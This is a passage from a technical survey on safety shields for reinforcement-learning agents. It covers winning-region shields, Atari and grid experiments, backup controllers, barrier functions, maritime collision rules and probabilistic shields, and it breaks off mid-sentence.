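The algorithm also detects impossible specifications. The specification is realisable with a capacity of 8 litres, but suppose the tank held only 7. Opening the valve at level 1 could bring the level to 7 within three seconds, so opening would never be safe. Keeping the valve closed could let the tank run dry, so the algorithm would remove the closed states one level after another. Closing the valve would then be unsafe too, and keeping it open could make the tank overflow. No states would remain, and the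 tool would report that the specification is not realisable.

### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two properties of these shields. The first is correctness, which means that the agent and the shield together never violate the specification and the shield always has a safe action to offer. This is true because every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the system there, however the environment responds. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training. It does assume that the system starts in the winning region, that the shield receives the correct labels, and that the world behaves as the model allows.

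The other property is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. For any blocked action, the proof constructs an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which every event the model allows has positive probability. If the shield allowed the action in this environment, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. A shield that relies only on this model must therefore block the action.

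Both properties are relative to the model, so a shield with minimum interference can still block actions that are safe in the real system. If the real outflow never exceeded 0.5 litres per second, the valve could safely close at 3 litres, but the shield would still keep it open. Rounding has a similar effect. The automaton treats any level below 1 litre as dry, so the shield keeps the valve open at 3.5 litres, although half a litre would be left after three seconds without inflow. A more precise model would permit more actions but have more states.

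Minimum interference also does not depend on how likely a violation is. The shield blocks an action that could cause a violation once in a billion years, just as it blocks one that would cause a violation immediately. The property also concerns only single actions, and Alshiekh and colleagues did not prove that their shield minimizes the total number of overrides in a run.

### A safe replacement may not be sensible

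When the shield overrides an action, the basic procedure replaces it with a safe action chosen arbitrarily in advance for each state. The water tank example doesn't show this freedom, because the valve has only two settings, so there is only one alternative to the overridden action.

Suppose a robot on a grid is about to move east into a square that a moving obstacle is also about to enter. Going north, south or west would be safe. If the shield always chooses west, the robot steps back, returns, and may meet the obstacle again. With unlucky timing, this could go on forever without violating the formula. The formula and the model establish that the backup is safe, but they don't rank the safe actions. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the shield's replacement may not be the optimal action.

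This is why it helps if the agent ranks several actions. If the robot ranks east first, north second and south third, the shield chooses north and the robot can go around the obstacle. Unless the agent ranks every action, all the ranked ones may be unsafe, and the shield then again makes an arbitrary choice.

A ranking depends on the agent's estimates of future reward, which may be close to random early in training. It also puts reward ahead of safety margins, so the robot may prefer the safe action that passes closest to the hazard. If a designer needs a particular kind of fallback, such as refilling the tank to 20 litres after the level has been low, the specification must include it. The synthesis algorithm then checks whether this requirement is compatible with the others.

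### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks using an ordinary desktop computer. Their 2017 preprint includes Seaquest, which the 2018 conference paper replaces with a maze modelled on Pac-Man.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s |
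| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | 2 s |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, changing the valve too soon | Less than 1 s |
| Pac-Man maze, 18 × 5 | Colliding with the ghost | Less than 7 s |
| Seaquest | Running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver when oxygen is sufficient | Not reported |

In the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for every pair of state and action. In the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues compared a shielded robot with two unshielded ones, one of which received a large penalty for each violation. Only the unshielded robots ever had negative rewards, and the one given the large penalty never reached the maximum reward.

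In the larger grid, an opponent circled the centre, and the robot proposed either one action or a ranked list of three. Only the robot that proposed three actions and received no penalty for overridden proposals found the optimal path. This is some evidence that the choice of replacement action affects what the agent learns as well as its immediate behaviour.

The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480 × 480 pixel area and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels. The agent was a small neural network. Without the shield, it was still crashing the car at the end of training. With the shield, it never crashed and learned faster.

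For the water tank, the researchers invented an energy curve with several local minima and trained two standard learning algorithms on it. Both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. In the maze, the shielded agent cleared the game from the first episode.

The absence of violations follows from the proof, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software works. The faster learning is an empirical finding, but the comparison favours the shielded agents. In the grids, the researchers computed the shields from exact models of the environment, while the unshielded agents had to learn the information in those shields by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues do not say how many training runs each curve represents.

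Könighofer and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with five runs per setting. A drone had to deliver packages in a grid while avoiding buildings and another drone, and the shield's model assumed that the other drone was trying to collide with it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, which never collided and needed a fraction of the training time.

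### Seaquest and other Atari games

Seaquest was the most difficult of these environments because the agent received only images of the screen. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and collects up to six divers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, which documents the version researchers use, oxygen falls at a constant rate and the submarine blows up if it does not surface in time. A player who surfaces with no divers loses a life, one who surfaces with one to five loses a diver, and one who surfaces with all six earns a bonus for the remaining oxygen.

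The shield took the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers from the game simulator's internal state, so it did not have to recognise anything in the images. The shielded submarine never broke either of the two rules, and it scored about the same as without the shield.

The two rules cover only part of what can go wrong, however. Neither forbids being hit by an enemy. If the oxygen runs low before the submarine has found a diver, the shield makes it surface, which satisfies the specification, but the agent still loses a life. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a fuller formula that forbids being hit and permits surfacing only with six divers, with very little oxygen, or with at least one diver and low oxygen.

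For most Atari games, nobody has a complete model from which to compute a shield. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used the game emulator instead. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested agents trained with five well-known algorithms. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, including some that look easy to satisfy, such as not overheating the gun in Assault. Only four properties held for all the agents.

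Their shield runs the emulator ahead from the current state, tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, and keeps the actions after which no violation can occur within that time. It picks the one that the agent scores highest. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent violations of all the properties that they considered simple. But the shield can't prevent a violation whose cause lies further back than it looks ahead. In Bowling, for example, the mistake that makes a ball miss every pin may happen hundreds of frames earlier. The winning region has no such limit, which is the main advantage of solving the full game. Looking ahead also requires an exact simulator that can start from any state, which isn't available for a real car or water tank.

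### Shielding in standard learning libraries

Tempest, a synthesis tool written in C++, computed a shield as a table of safe actions, but for years researchers had to write their own code to connect this table to their learning software, most of which is in Python. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer presented TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection through Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

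The user supplies four things:

- *A model of the environment* in PRISM, a language for describing systems with chance and several players.
- *A safety property*, for example «agent» Pmin=? [F "AgentCaught"]. This asks for the lowest probability of ever being caught that the agent can ensure, whatever its opponents do.
- *A threshold* for the acceptable risk, which would be zero for the water tank.
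- *A translation function* that converts each observation into a state of the model.

Before training, the library computes the risk of every action in every state and stores the results. During training, a wrapper around the environment applies the shield at each step, either as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

If the translation function converts an observation into the wrong state, the shield looks up its answer for that state instead of the actual one, and the guarantee may not hold. Pranger and Könighofer avoid this problem in MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. The software generates the PRISM model from the environment, so the two match by construction and the user doesn't have to write a translation function.

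They trained agents in two of these environments, with five runs per setting. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low. In the other environment, the agent crossed slippery tiles near lava. Two shields that allowed a small risk kept violations rare. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

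These results show that the toolchain works, but the environments are still small grids, much like those of 2018. Outside MiniGridSafe, users must still write the model themselves, which Pranger and Könighofer call a "formidable challenge". A second library, MASA, has similar wrappers. In one of the tutorials in MASA's *Shielding*, the user must reduce a Pac-Man game's observations to a small set of discrete states before the library can compute a shield.

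### Limits of scale

Solving a game takes time proportional to its size, which grows exponentially with the number of components in the model. One water tank has 600 working states, two have 600² = 360,000, and four have about 130 billion. If the tanks are independent, an engineer can compute a separate shield for each, but a rule that connects them, such as a ban on opening two valves at once, generally requires a joint game.

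Precision also adds states. If the engineer measures the level in tenths of a litre and lets the valve change at any tenth of a second, the model has 1,000 levels and the monitor has to count to 30 for each valve setting. One tank then has 60,000 working states, 100 times as many as before.

Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods can handle billions of states, partly by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, but that real applications may need far more. TempestPy is still limited to much smaller state spaces, which Pranger and Könighofer say is because it lists every state individually. They plan to switch to symbolic methods, which avoid this.

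Worst-case games can also fail for reasons unrelated to size. Goodall and Belardinelli follow the recommended settings for Atari games, under which the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In a worst-case game, the environment could keep repeating "down" until the oxygen ran out, however early the shield gave the command to surface. A shield for an Atari game with these settings has to account for how unlikely such a long run of repeats is.

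Positions, speeds and other continuous quantities have infinitely many values, so no table can list them all. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extended synthesis to formulas that contain statements about numbers as well as true-or-false propositions. Corsi and colleagues used such shields for a simulated agent that moves among obstacles in two dimensions. Five trained policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found that each would choose an unsafe action in some situations. In a further test, the policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one.

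A shield computed from a finite game looks up its answer at each step, but these shields had to work theirs out, which made the agent take 31 to 40 times as long to run. Yet they overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore used verification tools before deployment to find regions where the policy is certain to act safely, and ran the shield only outside those regions. This greatly reduced the overhead and kept the guarantee, but the verification applies only to one trained network, so it has to be repeated if the agent continues to learn.

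## Building a backup controller for continuous systems

To compute a shield for a vehicle from a finite game, an engineer has to divide the vehicle's positions and velocities into cells, and the number of cells soon becomes too large. Position and velocity in three dimensions make six quantities, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives a trillion cells.

Engineers therefore often start from a controller they already know how to build, such as one that brakes, and then prove from which states it keeps the system safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of states recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the backup keeps the system inside it. The paper uses a three-state toy system to show that staying within such a set can be too cautious.

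From the start, the agent can move to a second safe state. From there, the agent's controller leads back to the start, but the backup leads to disaster, so the recoverable set contains only the start. If the system must stay in that set, the agent can never act, even though it could safely move back and forth between the two states forever.

### Leaving the region with a way back

The safety controller of Abate and colleagues allows such excursions if the agent can show how it will return. It works with pairs (x, q), where x is the physical system's state and q is the monitor automaton's state. The system moves according to x⁺ = f(x, u, d), where u is the control input and d is a bounded disturbance. The designer supplies a backup controller and a set S_b of pairs from which the backup can satisfy the specification forever.

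The agent has to supply more than its next action. On request, it provides a plan, which is a sequence of control laws g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, each with a region of states where the agent intends to use it. A procedure called RECOVERY checks the plan:

1. Start with the current pair as the only possible one.
2. Request the next control law. If any possible state lies outside the region for that law, reject the plan.
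3. Compute every pair that could result under any disturbance, or a larger set that is easier to compute.
4. If all these pairs lie in S_b, accept the plan up to this point. Otherwise return to step 2, and reject the plan once it reaches a maximum length.

A second algorithm runs this check at every time step. If RECOVERY accepts the plan, the system applies g₀ and stores the rest. If RECOVERY rejects it, the system carries out the plan it stored one step earlier, which leads back to S_b, and the backup then takes over permanently.

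Abate and colleagues proved that a system that starts in S_b and follows this procedure never violates its safety specification. If RECOVERY rejects the first plan, the system is still in S_b and the backup works. After that, the system always has either a newly accepted plan or the remainder of an old one. Checking that each plan ends in S_b is enough. A monitor can never leave its "violated" state, so a run that ends in S_b can't have violated the specification on the way.

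In the toy system, the plan "use the agent's controller twice" ends at the start, so RECOVERY would accept it.

The method suits controllers that already plan ahead, such as model predictive controllers. Most reinforcement-learning policies output only one action at a time, so the designer would have to construct a plan from them. A crude estimate of the reachable states in step 3 also causes RECOVERY to reject plans that would have worked.

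### The car and the clock tower

Abate and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, with a rule taken from the film *Back to the Future*. The car had to be moving faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a clock tower 2.54 metres from the start. A person with a gamepad acted as the untrusted controller. The specification was:

(¬tower) U (tower ∧ fast)

The safety controller enforces only the safety part of this formula, which requires that the car never pass the tower too slowly. The car may still stop before it reaches the tower.

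The backup brakes the car to a stop before the tower. Once the car has passed the tower correctly, every state is in S_b. Before then, S_b contains only the states with v ≤ 1.66 − 0.69x, where x is the distance from the start in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, so the speed limit falls from 1.66 metres per second at the start to 0.28 after 2 metres. A car that had to stay in S_b throughout could therefore never build up enough speed to pass the tower.

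The researchers delayed the driver's commands by 250 milliseconds, which gave the safety controller a short sequence of future commands to check. In the run they describe, the driver first sent commands that were certain to take the car past the tower fast enough, so the safety controller let it leave S_b. The driver then sent commands that might have broken the rule. The safety controller switched to the stored commands, and the car passed the tower fast enough. By then, the way back to S_b was to drive past the tower, although the backup's own strategy is to brake. Abate and colleagues give no success rate over repeated runs.

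### Giving control back

Permanent takeover makes sense if a rejected plan means that the untrusted controller is broken. But a learning agent will propose unsafe actions as part of normal exploration, and permanent takeover would end its training at the first one. Letting the agent resume control in S_b keeps the guarantee. Abate and colleagues also suggest adding states to S_b whenever the system visits them with a verified way back.

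Miller and colleagues train a switching rule to choose between the two controllers at every step. The rule receives a reward for each step under the untrusted controller and a large penalty in unsafe states. They proved that, in a deterministic system with n states, a penalty of r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) is large enough to make the best switching rule safe, provided that a safe rule exists. Here r is the highest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. In their experiments, they replaced n with the maximum length of an episode. For 400 steps and γ = 0.995, the penalty is about 1,500 times r.

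This theorem applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues therefore tested their networks during training and selected from those that had been safe. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the selected networks caused no violations and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than rules based on predicted states. In two of the five scenarios, though, a rule that computed all reachable states used the untrusted controller more than the networks did.

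### A proof that supplies the monitor and the fallback

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate proofs in differential dynamic logic with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the train either brakes with deceleration B or speeds up with acceleration A. At position x and speed v, it may accelerate only if

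x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The terms vT + AT²/2 are the distance the train covers in one cycle of acceleration. The last term on the left is the distance it then needs to stop from its new speed.

Suppose the train is travelling at 30 metres per second, with A = 0.5 and B = 1 metre per second squared and T = 2 seconds. If it accelerates at A for one cycle, it covers 60 + 1 = 61 metres and reaches 31 metres per second, from which it needs 31²/2 = 480.5 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if e is at least 541.5 metres away. With 500 metres left, the shield blocks acceleration, and the train can still stop in time because braking immediately takes 450 metres.

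The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The invariant means that the train can still stop in time, and it implies x ≤ e. Braking preserves the invariant because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the train covers. Accelerating preserves it because the test above checks the same condition at the end of the longest possible cycle.

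The proven controller provides both parts of a shield. The monitor is the test for acceleration, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. The fallback is an action that is always allowed, here maximum braking. Feng and colleagues show that such a fallback exists whenever the engineer has proved that each state satisfying the invariant allows at least one action. In practice, the engineer specifies the fallback, since the proof requires finding one.

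A, B, T and e are symbols in the proof, so the proof holds for any train, but the values the shield uses for them must be right. If wet rails reduce the braking deceleration B from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, stopping from 30 metres per second takes 562.5 metres instead of 450. A shield that assumed B = 1 could let the train overshoot by 112.5 metres. If the engineer always assumes 0.8, the train is safe but brakes earlier than it needs to on dry days.

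### Tightening the bounds in operation

Feng and colleagues avoid this choice with an adaptive shield. The engineer proves the controller safe for all values of certain bounds, so they don't have to repeat the proof as the shield collects measurements and tightens those bounds.

In one of their models, the slope of the track is unknown. Suppose B = 1 and a downhill slope adds at most 0.3 metres per second squared to the train's acceleration. Without measurements of the slope, the shield has to use the worst-case deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 643 metres from 30 metres per second.

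Now suppose measurements show that the slope at the train's position adds at most 0.1, and that this effect can grow by at most 0.0001 per metre of track. Over the next 643 metres it can grow by 0.064, to 0.164. The effective deceleration is then at least 0.836, and the stopping distance falls to 538 metres. The train can keep its speed for another 105 metres.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound includes a margin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the allowed chance of a wrong bound is 1 in 100 million, the margin is 0.56 for one measurement. Averaging 100 measurements taken at the same place reduces it to 0.056. A moving train takes them at different places, and measurements from further away are less informative about the current slope. The shield therefore has to balance using more measurements against using only nearby ones.

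Each estimate also uses up part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. When the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving but still apply. A separate policy, which can be learned, decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. This policy has no access to the measured values, because it could otherwise learn to discard the unfavourable ones and make the track look flatter than it is. For a similar reason, the shield never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

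Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation. One train repeatedly crossed a hill, and another faced a new track in each episode. A robot with a lamp had to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft had to avoid another that might not be following the standard avoidance rules. The table gives average returns over three training runs.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
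|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on regular tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither type of shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost. The robot never learned to cross the river with the fixed shield. It learned to cross without a shield, but it often fell in during training and occasionally afterwards. The shields took up less than 15% of training time. Feng and colleagues had to prove 32 statements. Software could prove 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

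The guarantee requires the real system to match the model, including the distribution of the sensor noise. A sensor that always reads slightly low would break this assumption, and averaging more of its measurements would not help. The simulations matched the models by design, so they do not test this assumption.

### Barrier functions and deadlines

Another approach corrects the agent's commands gradually instead of switching to a separate controller. A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep to the condition

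dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant (unrelated to the discount factor). The system may approach the edge, but only at a rate that falls to zero as it gets there. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and γ = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At each step, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the agent's command that satisfies the condition.

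This simple h works only if the robot can change its speed instantly. For a vehicle with limited braking, h must include the stopping distance, as in the function given by the train's invariant, h = e − x − v²/(2B).

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) applies barrier functions to deadlines in signal temporal logic, including deadlines for reaching moving targets. The barrier function h is the time left minus the longest the robot might need to reach the target. Suppose a robot can move at 1 metre per second or faster under any disturbance, and a charging station 30 metres away can move at up to 0.25 metres per second. With 90 seconds left, the station could move 22.5 metres further away, so the robot might need 52.5 seconds and has 37.5 seconds to spare. With 40 seconds left at the same distance, it might need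 all 40 and has to go straight there. If the robot has several targets to visit, the method puts them in an order that can meet every deadline and enforces the deadline with the least time to spare.

They trained agents in simulation with two such rules. One required a visit to either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps:

G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger1 ∨ charger2)

The agents satisfied this rule in 99.56% of cases during training. The other rule added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, with a 10-step stay at each, and the rate fell to 95.2%. Both rules also reduced the agents' reward because the visits took time away from the main task.

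Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the robot's speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to satisfy, the optimiser relaxes the condition by ε. Yüksel and colleagues proved that the resulting delay is at most ε/γ, but the optimiser chooses ε during the run, so the theorem doesn't bound the delay in advance. Their model also lets the robot set its velocity directly, so the robot has no stopping distance. They leave vehicles with more complex motion to future work.

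Some rules require a specific manoeuvre as well as a safe distance. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* that barrier functions cannot easily enforce such rules. In their task, a robot that might come within 0.4 metres of an obstacle in the next second has to turn in a prescribed direction. They start from an engineer's controller, add random changes of limited size to its commands, and check many simulated runs against the temporal logic formula. The agent then learns to improve performance using only changes within the same limit, and they check the trained agent in the same way.

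The result is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. If 3,000 independent runs all satisfy the formula, an engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of runs from the same distribution would satisfy it. The method requires only a simulator or a system to test, not equations of motion.

### Collision rules for ships

Ships at sea must also make specific manoeuvres, so that other crews can recognise what they are doing. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translated the main international collision rules for two powered vessels into temporal logic. Two of their formulas, slightly simplified, are:

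G(stand-on → (no-turning U ¬stand-on))

G(emergency → (emergency-manoeuvre U resolved))

The first formula requires a ship with right of way to hold its course. Other rules cover crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, in which a ship must give way with a turn of at least 20 degrees. The emergency rule takes priority over all of these.

A state machine tracks which rule applies and determines which actions the agent may choose. When no rule applies, the agent can combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates. A ship with right of way must keep its course and speed. A ship that must give way can choose only turns that begin a verified manoeuvre. The software finds these turns by searching through manoeuvres of up to 200 seconds, assuming the other ship holds its course.

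The test for an emergency drops that assumption. It computes every position the other ship could reach within 180 seconds, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If the agent's ship would enter this area by holding its course, the emergency controller takes over. It has three modes:

- It normally steers behind the other ship's stern.
- If the ships are meeting nearly head-on, steering for the stern would make matters worse, so it turns 90 degrees.
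- If the other ship is approaching from behind and a short burst of speed is certain to resolve the emergency, it accelerates.

Control returns to the agent once the other ship is behind, moving away and more than a minimum distance off.

Krasowski and Althoff proved that the permitted actions comply with the formal rules, but they could not verify the emergency controller. The regulations require a ship to minimise the risk of collision without defining what this means, so they had no precise statement to prove. The emergency controller, which handles the most dangerous situations, is therefore the only part of the system that relies on engineering judgement and tests.

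They trained ten agents of each type to steer a simulated 175-metre container ship, using 2,000 constructed encounters and keeping 30% of them for testing:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic rules in the reward | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Traffic rules in the reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| No traffic rules in the reward, shield added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
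| Traffic rules in the reward, shield added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Trained with the shield | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

Rewarding compliance barely reduced collisions, while the shield eliminated them. Adding the shield only after training roughly halved the success rate, probably because it took the ships into situations the agents had rarely seen. This effect was much smaller in 49 less critical encounters reconstructed from ship-tracking data off the US coast. In those encounters, the shielded agents reached the goal in 78% to 82% of runs whether or not they had trained with the shield.

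In the constructed encounters, the other ship kept a nearly constant course and speed and did not react. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence that the controller can handle a ship that behaves erratically, and such ships are a main reason for having an emergency controller. The method also covers only two vessels. With three, the regulations can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, and they do not specify which duty comes first. The engineers also had to tune the time limits by hand so that a ship would not enter an emergency halfway through a correct manoeuvre, and they have not proved that their values always prevent this.

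The follow-up *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) presents software that searches for encounters in which the ship breaks the rules, then trains the agent on them. This training made the agent follow the rules more consistently in open-sea tests with two vessels.

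## Specifying an acceptable probability of failure

The shields for the water tank and the train allow no chance of a violation, however small. Such a rule blocks every action if all of them carry some tiny risk, and it may restrict the agent to a single course of action if that one is free of risk.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), measured the second effect in a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that ignored safety had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. A "never" shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

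A specification can instead bound the probability of reaching a bad state during the run. For the corridor, a limit of 20% would be:

P≤0.2 [F pit]

For a more elaborate safety formula, the bad states are the pairs whose monitor state is "violated".

Such a bound can be no lower than the minimum achievable risk, V_min(s), which is the probability of reaching a bad state from state s if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. For example, if V_min is 3% at the start, no shield can enforce a limit of 2%. V_min(s) is 1 if s is a bad state and 0 if some policy can always avoid bad states from s. Everywhere else, it is the lowest risk(s, a) among the available actions, where risk(s, a) is the average of V_min over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

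### Comparing an action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judged each action against the safest one available. Their delta-shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

Here δ is a ratio between 0 and 1, not a maximum risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action to take.

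The ratio gives odd results when the safest action's risk is high or zero. If the safest action has a 40% risk, δ = 0.5 allows an action with an 80% risk. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, as a strict "never" rule would. An additive version avoids this by allowing a fixed amount of risk above the minimum.

### How small risks add up

Neither version limits the risk of a whole run. An example from Heck and colleagues shows why. A robot has to cross three stretches of ice, and the designer accepts a 20% chance that it falls through. On each of the first two stretches, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of falling through. The third has the same 10% risk and no detour.

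| Robot's choices | Chance of falling through |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One detour and one shortcut | 19% |
| Two shortcuts | 27.1% |

At the first stretch, the shortcut has a risk of 19%, assuming the robot takes the detour later. The minimum risk is 10%, so a delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut. If the robot gets across, the risks are the same at the second stretch, so the shield allows that shortcut too. The total risk of taking both shortcuts is 27.1%.

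The fixed limit in Pranger and Könighofer's shields, risk(s, a) ≤ δ, has the same weakness. The shield checks this limit at each step without counting the risk the robot has already run. With a limit of 20%, it allows both shortcuts because each has a risk of 19% when the robot reaches it. With 20 optional shortcuts instead of two, it would allow all of them, and the total risk would be 89%.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still violate the specification with high probability. They considered judging each action by the worst the agent might do afterwards, but this could block every action.

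They also calculated risk over only the next ten steps, because the probability of failure over an unlimited run is often 1. In their Pac-Man tests with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three or four ghosts, looking ahead ten steps was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) kept the relative test and the limited look-ahead, but computed the risks while the agent was travelling between decisions.

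A shield with a short look-ahead can miss most of the danger. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a choice between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other offering more reward but with a risk of an accident. The shield allowed a 5% risk within its look-ahead. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no runs were unsafe.

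In another of their environments, the agent earned rewards by flying close to a gravity well. Extending the look-ahead from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### The impossibility result

A shield with memory can add up the risks on the ice, but Heck and colleagues proved that memory is not enough to give probabilistic shields both correctness and minimum interference. "Never" shields have both. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can make every agent safe without interfering with any agent that is already safe.

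Their proof uses a fork where chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that leads to certain failure. The threshold is 0.5.

| Policy | On the left | On the right | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risky | Safe | 50% |
| B | Safe | Risky | 50% |
| C | Risky | Risky | 100% |

Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the risky action. The shield should let it proceed if it is following policy A, which meets the threshold, but has to intervene on at least one side if it is following policy C. The shield can't distinguish A from C, because they differ only in what the agent would have done on the right.

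The shield must allow the risky action on the left to avoid interfering with A, and the one on the right to avoid interfering with B. A shield that allows both also permits C, which always fails.

The same argument works for other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, it is enough to add a first step that leads to the fork with probability 0.2 and to safety otherwise.

The result applies to shields that receive only the history of the run and the agent's current choice. A verifier with access to the complete policy could calculate the policy's total risk in advance, but would have to recalculate it whenever the agent learned something new.

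### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to assume what the agent would have done on the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the best case and another for the worst.

The *optimistic shield* treats the agent as if it would have acted as safely as possible on all other branches. It starts with a risk allowance equal to the threshold minus V_min at the start. For each choice, it subtracts

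Pr(reaching this point) × (risk of the choice − V_min of the state)

When a choice would use more than the remaining allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions.

On the ice, the allowance is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 19 − 10 = 9 of them. The second would use 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than the one point left, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 19%.

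At the fork, the allowance is 50 points. The risky action on the left uses 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the shield allows it. The same calculation allows the risky action on a run that goes right. The shield therefore allows Policy C, which is certain to fail, even though the limit is 50%. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on each run are ones that some safe policy could have made.

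The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible elsewhere. On the ice, the worst policy has a risk of 27.1%, so the agent must first make choices that lower this worst-case risk by 7.1 points. A detour on the first stretch lowers it to 19%, and the shield then allows the shortcut on the second. The shield blocks a shortcut on the first stretch because that choice doesn't lower the worst-case risk.

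This shield always keeps the total risk below the threshold. It blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have acted the same way so far, but such a policy often exists. At the fork, it blocks the risky action on both sides, although allowing it on one side would be safe.

### Saturated shields

A *saturated shield* is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. The fork has many saturated shields. One allows the risky action only on the left, another allows it only on the right, and a third allows it on each side with a probability of up to one half. They all satisfy the specification, so the designer needs another reason to prefer one.

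Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they approach one step by step, using a log of the agent's behaviour:

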